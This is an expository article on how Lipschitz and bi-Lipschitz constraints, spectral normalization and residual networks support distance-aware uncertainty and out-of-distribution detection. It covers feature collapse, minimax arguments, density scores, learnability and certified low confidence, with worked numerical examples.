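# Lipschitz and Bi-Lipschitz Constraints for Distance-Aware Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Detection

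## What the constraints are and what problem they address

A Lipschitz constraint limits how much a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. A bi-Lipschitz constraint also limits how much the function can shrink it. Researchers impose these constraints on neural networks for several purposes, including estimating uncertainty. If a network's internal features roughly preserve the distances between inputs, an input unlike the training data should have features far from those of the training data, and the network can then report low confidence.

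In an ordinary classifier, the feature extractor, which is every layer except the last, turns an input into a vector of features. The output layer multiplies those features by a weight vector for each class to produce one score (a logit) per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The largest probability is usually taken as the network's confidence. Liu, Padhy and colleagues explain in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) that this confidence depends on how far the features lie from the decision boundaries, the surfaces where two classes have equal scores, and not on how far the input is from the training data. An input unlike anything in the training set can therefore receive a confidence near 100% if its features lie far from the decision boundaries.

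### Why ReLU networks grow more confident away from the data

ReLU networks, a very common kind of neural network, replace negative intermediate values with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that when almost any input to such a network is multiplied by a growing number α, the network's confidence in some class tends to 1. Overconfidence therefore gets worse far from the training data.

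The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides input space into finitely many convex regions, within each of which every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A ray from the origin cannot re-enter a convex region it has left, so beyond some point it stays in a single region. There, each logit changes at a constant rate. The logit with the highest rate eventually exceeds the others by a margin that grows linearly with α, so its softmax probability approaches 1. For example, with two classes and a margin of 2α, confidence is 88% at α = 1 and 99.995% at α = 5.

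The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights in the outer region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak requirement, and that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not directly cover images. To see how much this matters, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until their classifiers reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor needed was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) and 8.1 for one trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10). When they then projected the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, confidence still exceeded 95% in at least 98.7% of cases on each of four data sets. The failure therefore also occurs within the valid pixel range, though these noise patterns were built to provoke it.

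Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, does not help, because the margin still grows without limit. A radial basis function (RBF) network avoids the problem because each score is a sum of terms that fade with distance from stored training points. Hein and colleagues proved that its predicted probabilities approach an even split between the classes as the input moves away from those points.

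### Terms for uncertainty and its measurement

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of a hundred dogs and one cat. It fails on many cats, and more pictures of cats would fix that. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. Sensor noise is the standard example, and Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, note that it would persist no matter how many readings engineers collected.

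Softmax probabilities don't reliably distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous, and then showed them pictures of clothing. The entropy of the softmax output, which measures how evenly the probability spreads over the classes, was consistently high for the ambiguous digits but ranged from low to high for the clothing.

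A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 30% of the predictions it makes with 30% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the predictions. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and 40 at 60% confidence and gets 65% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. A low ECE does not by itself make a model useful. Liu and colleagues point out that a predictor can be perfectly calibrated even if it ignores its input and guesses according to how common each class is.

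An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, such as a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, comes from a different source than the training data. OOD detection is the task of flagging such inputs, usually by scoring each input and comparing the score to a threshold. Near OOD inputs resemble the training data and are harder to flag than far OOD inputs.

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. If two OOD inputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two familiar ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the OOD input scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A detector with a high AUROC can still make bad errors. Valdenegro-Toro obtained 0.97 with a network trained on images of digits and tested on images of clothing, but the network gave some of the clothing images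 very low uncertainty.

OOD detection is also the most common proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty, as Hofman, Damke and colleagues note in *probly* (2026), a software package with a benchmark of uncertainty methods. Most of the evidence on distance-preserving networks comes from OOD detection experiments.

### The Lipschitz constant and spectral normalization

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

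‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. A function with L = 2 can at most double a distance. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant is the largest singular value of W, written σ(W): the greatest factor by which W lengthens any vector. The ReLU function has a constant of 1.

For layers applied in sequence, the product of their Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. Three layers with constants 2, 3 and 0.5, for example, cannot together stretch a distance by more than a factor of 3. The network's actual constant may be much lower, because consecutive layers may stretch different directions. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, the product bound is 4, but the two layers together leave the input unchanged, so their actual constant is 1.

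Spectral normalization controls this product by rescaling each weight matrix. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to stabilise networks that learn to generate images, a purpose unrelated to uncertainty. The method divides each weight matrix W by its largest singular value, σ(W), so that the largest singular value of every layer becomes 1. Multiplying the rescaled matrix by a number c sets the layer's bound to c instead.

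Calculating σ(W) exactly at every training step would be slow, so training uses an estimate from power iteration instead. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) triples the length of vectors along (1, 1) and preserves the length of vectors along (1, −1), so its singular values are 3 and 1. Power iteration starts with a vector, say u = (1, 0), and repeats three steps.

1. Multiply u by the transpose of W, which gives (2, 1), and rescale the result to length 1: v ≈ (0.894, 0.447).
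2. Multiply v by W, which gives about (2.236, 1.789). The length of this vector, 2.864, is the first estimate of σ(W).
3. Rescale that vector to length 1 and use it as the new u.

A second round gives 2.998, close to the true value of 3. Each round lengthens the part of the vector along (1, 1) more than the rest, so the vector turns towards the direction of greatest stretch. Dividing W by 3 leaves a matrix with singular values 1 and 1/3.

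Weights change little from one training step to the next, so Miyato and colleagues reuse u from the previous step and run only one round per step. The estimate can be too low but never too high, so a normalized layer may slightly exceed its bound. Stopping after the first round above would leave a largest singular value of about 1.05. In their networks, the layers mostly stayed within 0.05 of the target.

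Ordinary batch normalization can break the bound by much more, even when the convolutions are normalized. Batch normalization layers rescale each feature by its spread over a batch of examples, and they have Lipschitz constants of their own. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports constants up to about 12 for these layers in trained networks.

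### Feature collapse and the need for a lower bound

An upper Lipschitz bound does not keep different inputs apart. A constant map sends every input to the same feature vector, and it satisfies every upper bound because its Lipschitz constant is zero. Spectral normalization also permits maps that discard only part of the input. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) has a largest singular value of 1, so normalization does not change it, but it maps (3, 0) and (3, 50) to the same point. If one of these inputs is a training example and the other was not in the training data, no output layer can distinguish them.

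Feature collapse is the mapping of unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated it with two clusters of points in a plane, one per class, and a grid of unrelated points around them. An unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a single line, placing a marked point that had been far from both clusters on top of one of them. A network with spectral normalization and residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, preserved the points' relative positions. Feature collapse is distinct from neural collapse, in which the features of training examples from the same class draw together, although *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two are closely related.

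Feature collapse can go undetected when only test accuracy is measured. In a toy experiment in *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022), networks with and without collapse performed equally well on test data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found a similar problem in a model that applies a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, to a network's features. Trained on CIFAR-10, the model classified 93.6% of test images correctly, but its AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers was 0.498, about the same as random guessing. With a constrained feature extractor, the AUROC rose to 0.959. However, they also changed the network architecture, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the constraint alone.

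The remedy is to add a lower bound. A feature extractor h is bi-Lipschitz if there are constants 0 < L₁ ≤ L₂ such that

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

for all pairs of inputs, where d is some meaningful distance between inputs. With L₁ = 0.5, an input 10 units from the nearest training example has features at least 5 units from those of any training example. The literature often calls the effect of the lower bound sensitivity and that of the upper bound smoothness.

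*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) describes bi-Lipschitzness as indispensable because detection is impossible in principle when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have overlapping features. That reason is sound, but it does not show that bi-Lipschitzness is indispensable. Detection requires the network to keep unfamiliar inputs separate from familiar ones, not to preserve every distance between inputs. For example, a network could map two pictures of the same cat to the same features without harming detection.

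A tighter upper bound may even be harmful. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) cites a theorem that, for Gaussian inputs, a smaller Lipschitz constant concentrates the outputs more closely around their mean, and infers that collapse increases. But a smaller constant does not necessarily make detection harder. Multiplying all features by 0.1 cuts the constant tenfold without changing their relative positions, and a detector can adjust its scale to match. The harm occurs when the distance between unfamiliar and familiar inputs in feature space shrinks relative to the spread of the familiar ones.

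In practice, the lower bound must come from something other than spectral normalization. SNGP relies on residual connections, which prevent a block from erasing its input if the part it adds is weak enough. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that these connections accounted for most of the reduction in collapse. DUQ, from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), instead uses a gradient penalty, an extra term in the training loss that pushes the network's rate of change towards a chosen value. The penalty acts only at the inputs where it is computed during training.

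Distance-preserving features also need an output layer that uses them. Liu and colleagues call a model distance-aware if its uncertainty rises with an input's distance from the training data, and they justify this property with a worst-case (minimax) argument. On a toy data set, spectral normalization with an ordinary output layer still gave high confidence far from the data, as did a Gaussian process output layer without spectral normalization. Confidence dropped far from the data only when they combined spectral normalization with the Gaussian process layer.

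### The difference from adversarial robustness

Lipschitz constraints are also widely used to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly to change a classifier's answer. Only the upper bound matters for this use. If the logit vector has Lipschitz constant L and the top class leads by a margin m, no change to the input smaller than m/(√2 · L) can alter the answer. With a margin of 2 and L = 1, that radius is about 1.41. A smaller L at the same margin gives a larger radius, and the calculation does not require different inputs to have different features.

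A constant map is perfectly robust by this standard, because changing the input never changes its output. But it can't classify accurately, so training on labels forces a network to keep the differences that separate the known classes. If the training data includes cats but no foxes, nothing in the labels requires the network to keep the differences between the two. A network can therefore be accurate and provably robust to small changes, and still map a fox to the same features as a cat.

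## The mathematical argument for preserving distance, and its conditions

Liu and colleagues use a worst-case analysis to determine what a classifier should predict for an input about which its training data carry no information. From the result, they argue that a model needs distance awareness and therefore a bi-Lipschitz feature extractor. The worst-case result is proven, but the rest of the argument depends on assumptions that image classifiers often fail to meet.

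### Why a uniform prediction is safest

Liu and colleagues divide all possible inputs into a familiar region, which the training data come from, and everything else. For a weather chatbot, the familiar region is weather questions, and the rest is anything else a user might type. More training data provides information about the correct labels only inside the familiar region.

The argument compares predictions using a strictly proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Examples are the log score, which is −ln of the probability given to the correct class, and the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others). The expected calibration error is not strictly proper, because other predictions can also reach its minimum.

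Nobody can minimise the expected loss over all inputs, because the labels outside the familiar region are unknown. Liu and colleagues therefore look for the prediction p that minimises the worst-case loss S over all possible true distributions p*.

min over p of [ max over p* of S(p, p*) ]

p* must agree with the training data inside the familiar region but can be anything outside it, and the label of one unfamiliar input doesn't constrain the label of another. The problem can therefore be solved separately at each unfamiliar input, where the best prediction gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K.

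The proof is short for the log score. The K probabilities sum to 1, so at least one class gets 1/K or less. If that class is correct, the loss is at least ln K. The uniform prediction has a loss of exactly ln K whichever class is correct, and every other prediction has a larger worst-case loss. With two classes, a 90/10 prediction has a loss of 2.30 if the less likely class is correct, while an even split always has a loss of 0.69. Under the Brier score, these losses are 1.62 and 0.5. Liu and colleagues extend the result to a broad family of scoring rules using a theorem by Grünwald and Dawid, which shows that the minimax prediction is the one with the highest entropy.

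Their full solution combines the two regions:

p(y | x) = p(y | x, familiar) × P(familiar) + (1/K) × P(unfamiliar)

The proof assumes that the regions do not overlap, so each input is either familiar or not, and the formula returns either the trained model's prediction or the uniform one. A real model has only an estimate of the probability that an input is familiar, and the weighted average is then not the minimax answer. Suppose an input has a 70% chance of being familiar, and the trained model would give class A, one of two classes, a probability of 95%. The formula gives 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 81.5%. But if class A never occurs among unfamiliar inputs, its true probability is only 0.7 × 0.95 = 66.5%. This is the highest-entropy possibility, so by Grünwald and Dawid's theorem it is the minimax prediction. The formula therefore lowers the model's confidence, but by less than its own worst-case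 standard requires.

For some unfamiliar inputs, however, a uniform prediction is too cautious. Liu and colleagues note that it assumes that an adversary chooses the labels and that the classes have distinct meanings. If a classifier with a "truck" class is given a pickup truck, "truck" is a more sensible answer than an even split over all classes.

### From familiarity to distance

The best prediction depends on whether an input is familiar, so the proof supports the claim that a model must estimate familiarity. Liu and colleagues make a stronger claim, that minimax-optimal uncertainty requires distance awareness, meaning a good notion of the input's distance from the training data. Distance is one way to estimate familiarity, but a classifier trained to separate familiar images from a collection of unfamiliar ones could also do it without computing any distance. Using distance is attractive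 mainly when no such collection exists.

Their formal definition applies to a summary u of the model's predictions, such as the entropy or the variance. The model is distance-aware if

u(x) = v(d(x)),

where v is a monotonic function and d(x) is the mean distance from x to the training data.

The mean distance is a poor choice when the data form separate clusters. Suppose half the training data lie at −10 on a line and half at +10. The mean distance is (0 + 20)/2 = 10 at +10 and (10 + 10)/2 = 10 at 0. A model that satisfies the definition must therefore be as uncertain in the middle, where it has no data, as at the clusters. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gave an earlier version of the argument using the mean squared distance, which does worse. The mean squared distance is 100 in the middle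 and 200 at the clusters, so the middle counts as closer to the data than the clusters do.

Both papers give a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel as the classic example of a distance-aware model. This kernel measures the similarity of two inputs as exp(−½ × distance²), and the model's variance is close to its maximum of 1 wherever the similarity to every training point is close to 0. In the middle of the line, the similarity to either cluster is exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²², so the variance is almost exactly 1. It is much lower at the clusters. The variance should differ between these two places, but because it does, the Gaussian process does not satisfy the definition.

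Replacing the mean with the distance to the nearest training point fixes this example but still does not describe the Gaussian process exactly. The variance is 0.63 at an input 1 unit from a single noise-free training point, but 0.35 at an input midway between two such points, each 1 unit away. The rest of the argument depends only on a looser property of the Gaussian process, which is that uncertainty approaches its maximum when an input is far from every training point.

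### The two conditions on the network

Liu and colleagues impose one condition on each part of the network, the feature extractor h and the output layer. The feature extractor must be bi-Lipschitz, so that distances in feature space reflect distances between inputs. The output layer must be distance-aware in feature space, which a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel achieves in the looser sense.

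The lower bound L₁ links the two conditions. If an input lies at distance d from a training example, their features are at least L₁d apart, so the kernel gives them a similarity of at most exp(−½L₁²d²). With L₁ = 0.5 and d = 10, that is exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004. Liu and colleagues use this reasoning to show that the predictions of SNGP, the method they built on the argument, approach a uniform distribution as the distance to the training data grows without limit. The upper bound L₂ stops small, meaningless changes such as pixel noise from moving a familiar input far away in feature space.

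Distances between images are bounded. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so if each number lies between 0 and 1, no two images are more than √3072 ≈ 55 units apart. L₁ must therefore be large enough to guarantee a noticeable difference in features within that range. With L₁ = 0.001, two images 55 units apart could have features only 0.055 apart, and the kernel would give them a similarity above 0.99.

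### The bounds for a residual network

Residual networks offer a way to obtain both bounds. Each block computes x + g(x), where g is a small network. If every g has a Lipschitz constant of at most α, with α below 1, then a network of n blocks is bi-Lipschitz with

L₁ = (1 − α)ⁿ and L₂ = (1 + α)ⁿ.

The proof needs only the triangle inequality. Take one block, h(x) = x + g(x), and two inputs x and x′. Since x − x′ equals [h(x) − h(x′)] − [g(x) − g(x′)],

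‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ + ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ + α‖x − x′‖.

Subtracting α‖x − x′‖ from both sides gives the lower bound for one block:

(1 − α)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖.

The upper bound follows in the same way:

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − x′‖.

Each block takes the previous block's output as its input, so the factors multiply, and n blocks give the nth powers.

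These powers make the guarantee very sensitive to α. For ten blocks:

| α | L₁ | L₂ | L₂/L₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.00098 | 58 | 59,049 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 613 | 6 × 10¹² |

The ratio in the last column matters more than either bound alone, because rescaling all the features changes both bounds by the same factor. A network reaches the full ratio if each g multiplies one coordinate by −α and another by +α, since ten blocks then multiply the first coordinate by (1 − α)¹⁰ and the second by (1 + α)¹⁰. With α = 0.9, the lower bound is 10⁻¹⁰, which is positive but too small to be useful in practice. A trained network may preserve distances much better than this worst case, but the proposition would not explain why.

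When α ≥ 1, there is no positive lower bound, because g(x) = −x is allowed and the block then maps every input to zero. The formula (1 − α)ⁿ can still give a small positive number, as it does for α = 1.5 and ten blocks, but that number is not a valid lower bound.

In practice, Liu and colleagues set larger limits on each layer's largest singular value, using 6 for the image classifiers and 10 for a network that classified bacterial DNA, which had no residual blocks. For a language model they used 0.95, but only on one dense layer near the output. None of these five benchmark set-ups satisfies the proposition's conditions. Liu and colleagues explain that a very tight bound pushes each block towards leaving its input unchanged, which limits what the network can learn, and that strict preservation of distance is "both impossible and likely undesirable". They aimed for approximate preservation,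 which the proposition motivates but does not guarantee.

### When features have fewer dimensions than inputs

The proposition also assumes that inputs and features have the same number of dimensions. Image classifiers usually reduce the number, and Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that no map from n dimensions to fewer than n can be bi-Lipschitz over the whole input space. A bi-Lipschitz map is continuous, and its positive lower bound makes it one-to-one, because different inputs must have different features. Brouwer proved in 1911 that no continuous one-to-one map exists from an open region, however small, into a lower dimension, so restricting pixels to their valid range does not avoid the problem.

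In a second argument, Smith and colleagues show how to find distant inputs with nearly identical features. At any input, a smooth map into fewer dimensions has at least one direction in which its rate of change is zero. A step of length ε in that direction changes the features by order ε². Taking 10/ε such steps without doubling back covers a distance of order 10, while the features change only by order 10ε. Smaller steps therefore bring the features as close together as desired while the inputs remain far apart.

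The theorem does not prevent a network from preserving distances on a smaller set of inputs. Photographs of real objects probably occupy a small, lower-dimensional part of pixel space, and Liu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that distances can roughly survive a large reduction in dimension. For example, a map that drops the vertical coordinate of each point in a plane preserves every distance along the horizontal axis. But unfamiliar inputs may lie off that axis, and the map sends each of them to the same place as a point on it.

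Smith and colleagues offer a partial reply for convolutional networks, based on spatial frequency. Low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness across an image, and high frequencies are fine detail. A layer that reduces an image's size can be split into an operation that keeps the size and a step that discards pixels at regular intervals. Keeping every second pixel of the row 0, 1, 0, 1 gives 0, 0, the same as for an all-black row, so the fine stripes disappear. Broad differences survive this step, so if residual blocks preserve low-frequency distances, images that differ in their broad structure should remain distinguishable after the reduction.

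Their theorem to this effect assumes that g is a contraction (α below 1) and that low frequencies dominate the difference between two images, meaning that the low-frequency band contains more of the difference than any other band of equal width. Under these assumptions, they claim, the block keeps the low-frequency distance above a positive multiple of its original value. To extend this to a whole network, low frequencies must also dominate the differences between feature maps at every intermediate layer. They did not prove that this condition holds.

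A row of four pixels shows that the theorem fails as stated. Compare x = (11, 11, 11, −9) with y = (0, 0, 0, 0). Their difference has magnitude 24 at the lowest frequency, which is the sum of the values, and 20 at each of the others, so the lowest frequency dominates. Let g(x) = −(8/11) × ReLU(x), which is a contraction. The block x + g(x) turns x into (3, 3, 3, −9) and leaves y unchanged, so the difference at the lowest frequency falls from 24 to zero. The proof wrongly treats two measures of size as interchangeable, using a sum of magnitudes in one step and Euclidean length in the next.

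The case for low-frequency preservation therefore rests on measurements. Smith and colleagues trained networks on three image data sets and checked how often g shrank low-frequency distances between pairs of images. With α below 1, it did so for every pair they checked. However, if they removed the high frequencies before applying g, as they describe, those results were guaranteed, because a contraction shrinks the distance between any two inputs, including filtered images.

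The networks with looser bounds or none are more informative. On MNIST, g shrank the distances for only 55% to 69% of pairs in the first block, but for at least 96% in later blocks. On CIFAR-10, it did so for every pair tested, even in the unconstrained network, which suggests that training alone can produce this behaviour. That network also had the highest average AUROC for detecting house numbers, 0.956 against 0.917 to 0.941 for the constrained networks.

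Smith and colleagues also searched for collisions. On CIFAR-10, the search moved images by 4.47 units while moving the features by only 0.89 with a bound of 0.9 and 0.71 with a bound of 6, so tighter bounds helped a little. Contrary to the theory, restricting the search to low-frequency changes did not make collisions harder to find, and the features moved by only 0.63 and 0.50. When they added a filter after every block to remove high frequencies, low-frequency changes moved the features substantially, but the network lost a lot of accuracy.

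### Which distance the network preserves

The definition of distance awareness uses a "suitable" metric, one that measures meaningful differences between inputs, such as how much two sentences differ in meaning. Spectral normalization controls Euclidean distance, which for images is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values.

Two images that look alike can be farther apart in pixel distance than two images of different digits. Suppose a handwritten 1 is a mostly black image of 28 × 28 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Adding 0.2 to every pixel barely changes what a person sees, but it moves the image by about 5.6 units. Turning eight black pixels white to make the 1 into a 7 moves it by only 2.8. With L₁ = 0.9 and L₂ = 1.1, the features of the brightened 1 must be at least 5.0 units from those of the original, while the features of the 7 can be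 at most 3.1 units away. Moving L₁ and L₂ closer to 1 widens this guaranteed gap.

In 2020, Liu and colleagues argued that the bi-Lipschitz condition usually gives a semantically meaningful distance, because the upper bound limits sensitivity to meaningless changes and the lower bound preserves sensitivity to meaningful ones. But if the bounds are stated in terms of pixel distance, each bound applies to both kinds of change, so the lower bound requires the features to change with brightness as well as with shape.

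Their 2022 paper gives a more careful reply. It uses the ratio ρ of meaningful distance to surface distance for each pair of inputs. If h preserves the surface distance with constants L₁ and L₂, it also preserves the meaningful distance for that pair, with constants L₁/ρ and L₂/ρ. This is correct, but ρ varies from pair to pair. It is large when a small edit, such as adding "not", reverses a sentence's meaning, and small when rewording changes many characters but keeps the meaning. If ρ ranges from 0.01 to 10, the constants that hold for all pairs are L₁/10 and L₂/0.01, and the ratio of the upper to the lower is 1,000 times L₂/L₁. The guarantee still holds, but it may be almost useless for judging which of two inputs is more unfamiliar.

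Liu and colleagues accept that the guarantee is loose. They describe data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its examples, as a complementary way to bring in knowledge of which differences matter. Training on brightened digits can make the features insensitive to brightness, and pre-training on a large body of text can do something similar for language. Liu and colleagues left the hidden layers of their language model unconstrained because they found that pre-training already preserved distances well enough and that further constraints might do harm. Spectral normalization doesn't need to know which differences matter, so it is widely applicable but cannot favour the meaningful ones.

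### Preserved distances do not preserve densities

Some detectors score an input by the probability density of its features instead of by distance, so they treat features in a sparsely populated region as unfamiliar. Bi-Lipschitz bounds protect these scores much less well than distance-based scores, because small changes in distance can accumulate into very large changes in density.

An invertible map lowers the probability density where it stretches a region and raises it where it compresses one, because the same probability then covers a larger or smaller volume. In one dimension, suppose the density is 1.0 at point A and 0.9 at point B. A map that multiplies distances by 1.1 near A and by 0.9 near B changes these densities to 0.91 and 1.0. B now looks more typical than A, although the map has changed no distance by more than 10%.

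In D dimensions, the volume can change by any factor between L₁ᴰ and L₂ᴰ. The possible shifts in log density therefore span a range of

D × ln(L₂/L₁).

With 3,072 dimensions and distance bounds of 0.9 and 1.1, the map can change the difference in log density between two inputs by up to 3072 × ln(1.1/0.9) ≈ 616 nats, where a nat is one unit of natural logarithm. It can therefore reverse which input has the higher density, even if one density is about 10²⁶⁷ times the other. The formula applies only to maps that keep the number of dimensions. Maps that reduce it also do not satisfy the lower bound on distances.

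Distances are far more stable. If one input is more than L₂/L₁ ≈ 1.22 times as far from a training example as another input is, it stays farther from that example in feature space, whatever the number of dimensions. The bounds therefore suit a distance-based output layer better than a density-based one, though they do not show that density scores fail in practice.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, proved a more general result about invertible maps without tight bounds. They start from the principle that an invertible change of representation loses no information, so with unlimited data it should not change which inputs count as anomalies. Density scores violate this principle because, for almost any data distribution and any desired positive scores, they can construct an invertible map that makes each point's density equal its desired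 score. They also show that a map can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution. Knowing that the features follow a standard Gaussian distribution, for instance, does not reveal which inputs lie near its centre.

The first construction stretches or compresses only one coordinate, so bi-Lipschitz bounds of 0.9 and 1.1 would limit its effect to a range of about 0.2 nats. But the bounds permit the same range in every coordinate, and over 3,072 coordinates this adds up to the full 616 nats. The constraint does limit the distortion, but in high dimensions the limit is too loose to protect the ranking.

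Le Lan and Dinh also show that the original pixel values have no special status. They generated an image in which a few white pixels stand out against black ones. The white pixels were about a thousandth as common as the black ones, but they also occupied a thousandth as much volume in colour space, so their density was the same. A perfect density model would flag a few dark grey pixels that a viewer would hardly notice, but not the white ones.

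One remedy is to divide the density of the familiar data by that of a chosen background distribution. A change of representation multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the factor cancels in the ratio. However, this requires an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed.

### When OOD detection is learnable at all

Even a perfect choice of features cannot make OOD detection possible in every case. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies whether OOD detection is possible using probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory. In this theory, a problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training examples, is guaranteed to come close to the best classifier available to it. In OOD detection, the algorithm is trained only on familiar examples but must do well on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones.

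They derived a condition that must hold whenever detection is learnable. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), writes it as an equation between the lowest achievable risks:

lowest total risk = (1 − π) × lowest risk on familiar inputs + π × lowest risk on unfamiliar inputs,

where π is the share of unfamiliar inputs. In other words, doing as well as possible on one kind of input must not require doing worse on the other.

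Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs breaks this condition. Suppose that familiar inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and half of all test inputs are unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar inputs lie between 2 and 3, the best rule accepts everything from 0 to 1 and makes no errors. If they lie between 0.5 and 0.6, the best rule rejects everything in that range, including a tenth of the familiar inputs. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can determine from them which rule to use.

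A lack of overlap is not sufficient either. The extended version shows that without overlap, and under some further assumptions, detection is learnable only if the algorithm can choose from every possible classifier, except perhaps the one that labels every input as unfamiliar. Any further restriction on the classifiers, such as a Lipschitz bound, rules out a guarantee for all possible unfamiliar distributions in this setting.

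*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) calls the existing theory highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. It distinguishes uniform learnability, where the same number of training examples must suffice for every problem in a class, from non-uniform learnability, where the number may depend on the problem. Several negative results become positive under the non-uniform standard, and for those cases the paper gives algorithms and estimates how many examples are needed.

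The worst-case argument of Liu and colleagues assumes that in-distribution and out-of-distribution data do not overlap. Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical of that assumption for images. Adding even slight Gaussian noise to a set of house-number photographs or a set of animal photographs gives every possible image a non-zero density under that set's distribution, so the two distributions overlap even though the photographs may seem entirely separate. The
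 amount of overlap is then what matters in practice.

An assumption about distance can make the problem solvable. Suppose that every familiar test input lies within a distance s of some training example, and that every unfamiliar input lies at least r from all of them. After a bi-Lipschitz map, the nearest training features are at most L₂s away for a familiar input and at least L₁r away for an unfamiliar one. A threshold separates the two perfectly if

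r/s > L₂/L₁.

With ten residual blocks and α = 0.1, unfamiliar inputs must be at least 7.4 times as far from the training data as familiar ones. With α = 0.5, the factor is 59,049. More training data reduce s, but only slowly in high dimensions. Ten examples can cover a line of length 1 so that no point is more than 0.05 from an example, but the same spacing along each of ten coordinates takes ten billion examples. Photographs fill only a small part of pixel space, so covering them takes far fewer examples than this suggests. But the gap r depends on the unfamiliar inputs, so it cannot be determined from familiar training data.

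## Proofs and certificates of low confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier that preserves distances between inputs can still be confident on an unfamiliar one, so researchers have proved two kinds of guarantee that limit confidence more directly. An asymptotic guarantee limits confidence on every input that is far enough from all the training data. It may not cover a picture of a fox given to a classifier of cats and dogs, because the fox could resemble the training data. A certificate limits confidence throughout a ball around one given input. A certificate for the fox can show that no small change to the picture will make the classifier confident about it, but it covers nothing outside that ball.

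### Low confidence far from the training data

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, proved guarantees of both kinds. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), combines an ordinary classifier with two density models, one fitted to the training data and the other to a large collection of unrelated images. Each is a Gaussian mixture, a sum of 100 bell-shaped bumps. With K classes, the final prediction is

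p(y | x) = [p(y | x, familiar) × p_in(x) + (1/K) × p_out(x)] / [p_in(x) + p_out(x)],

where p_in and p_out are the two densities. This is the same weighted average of a trained prediction and a uniform one that Liu and colleagues later derived from their worst-case argument. The densities supply the probability that the input is familiar.

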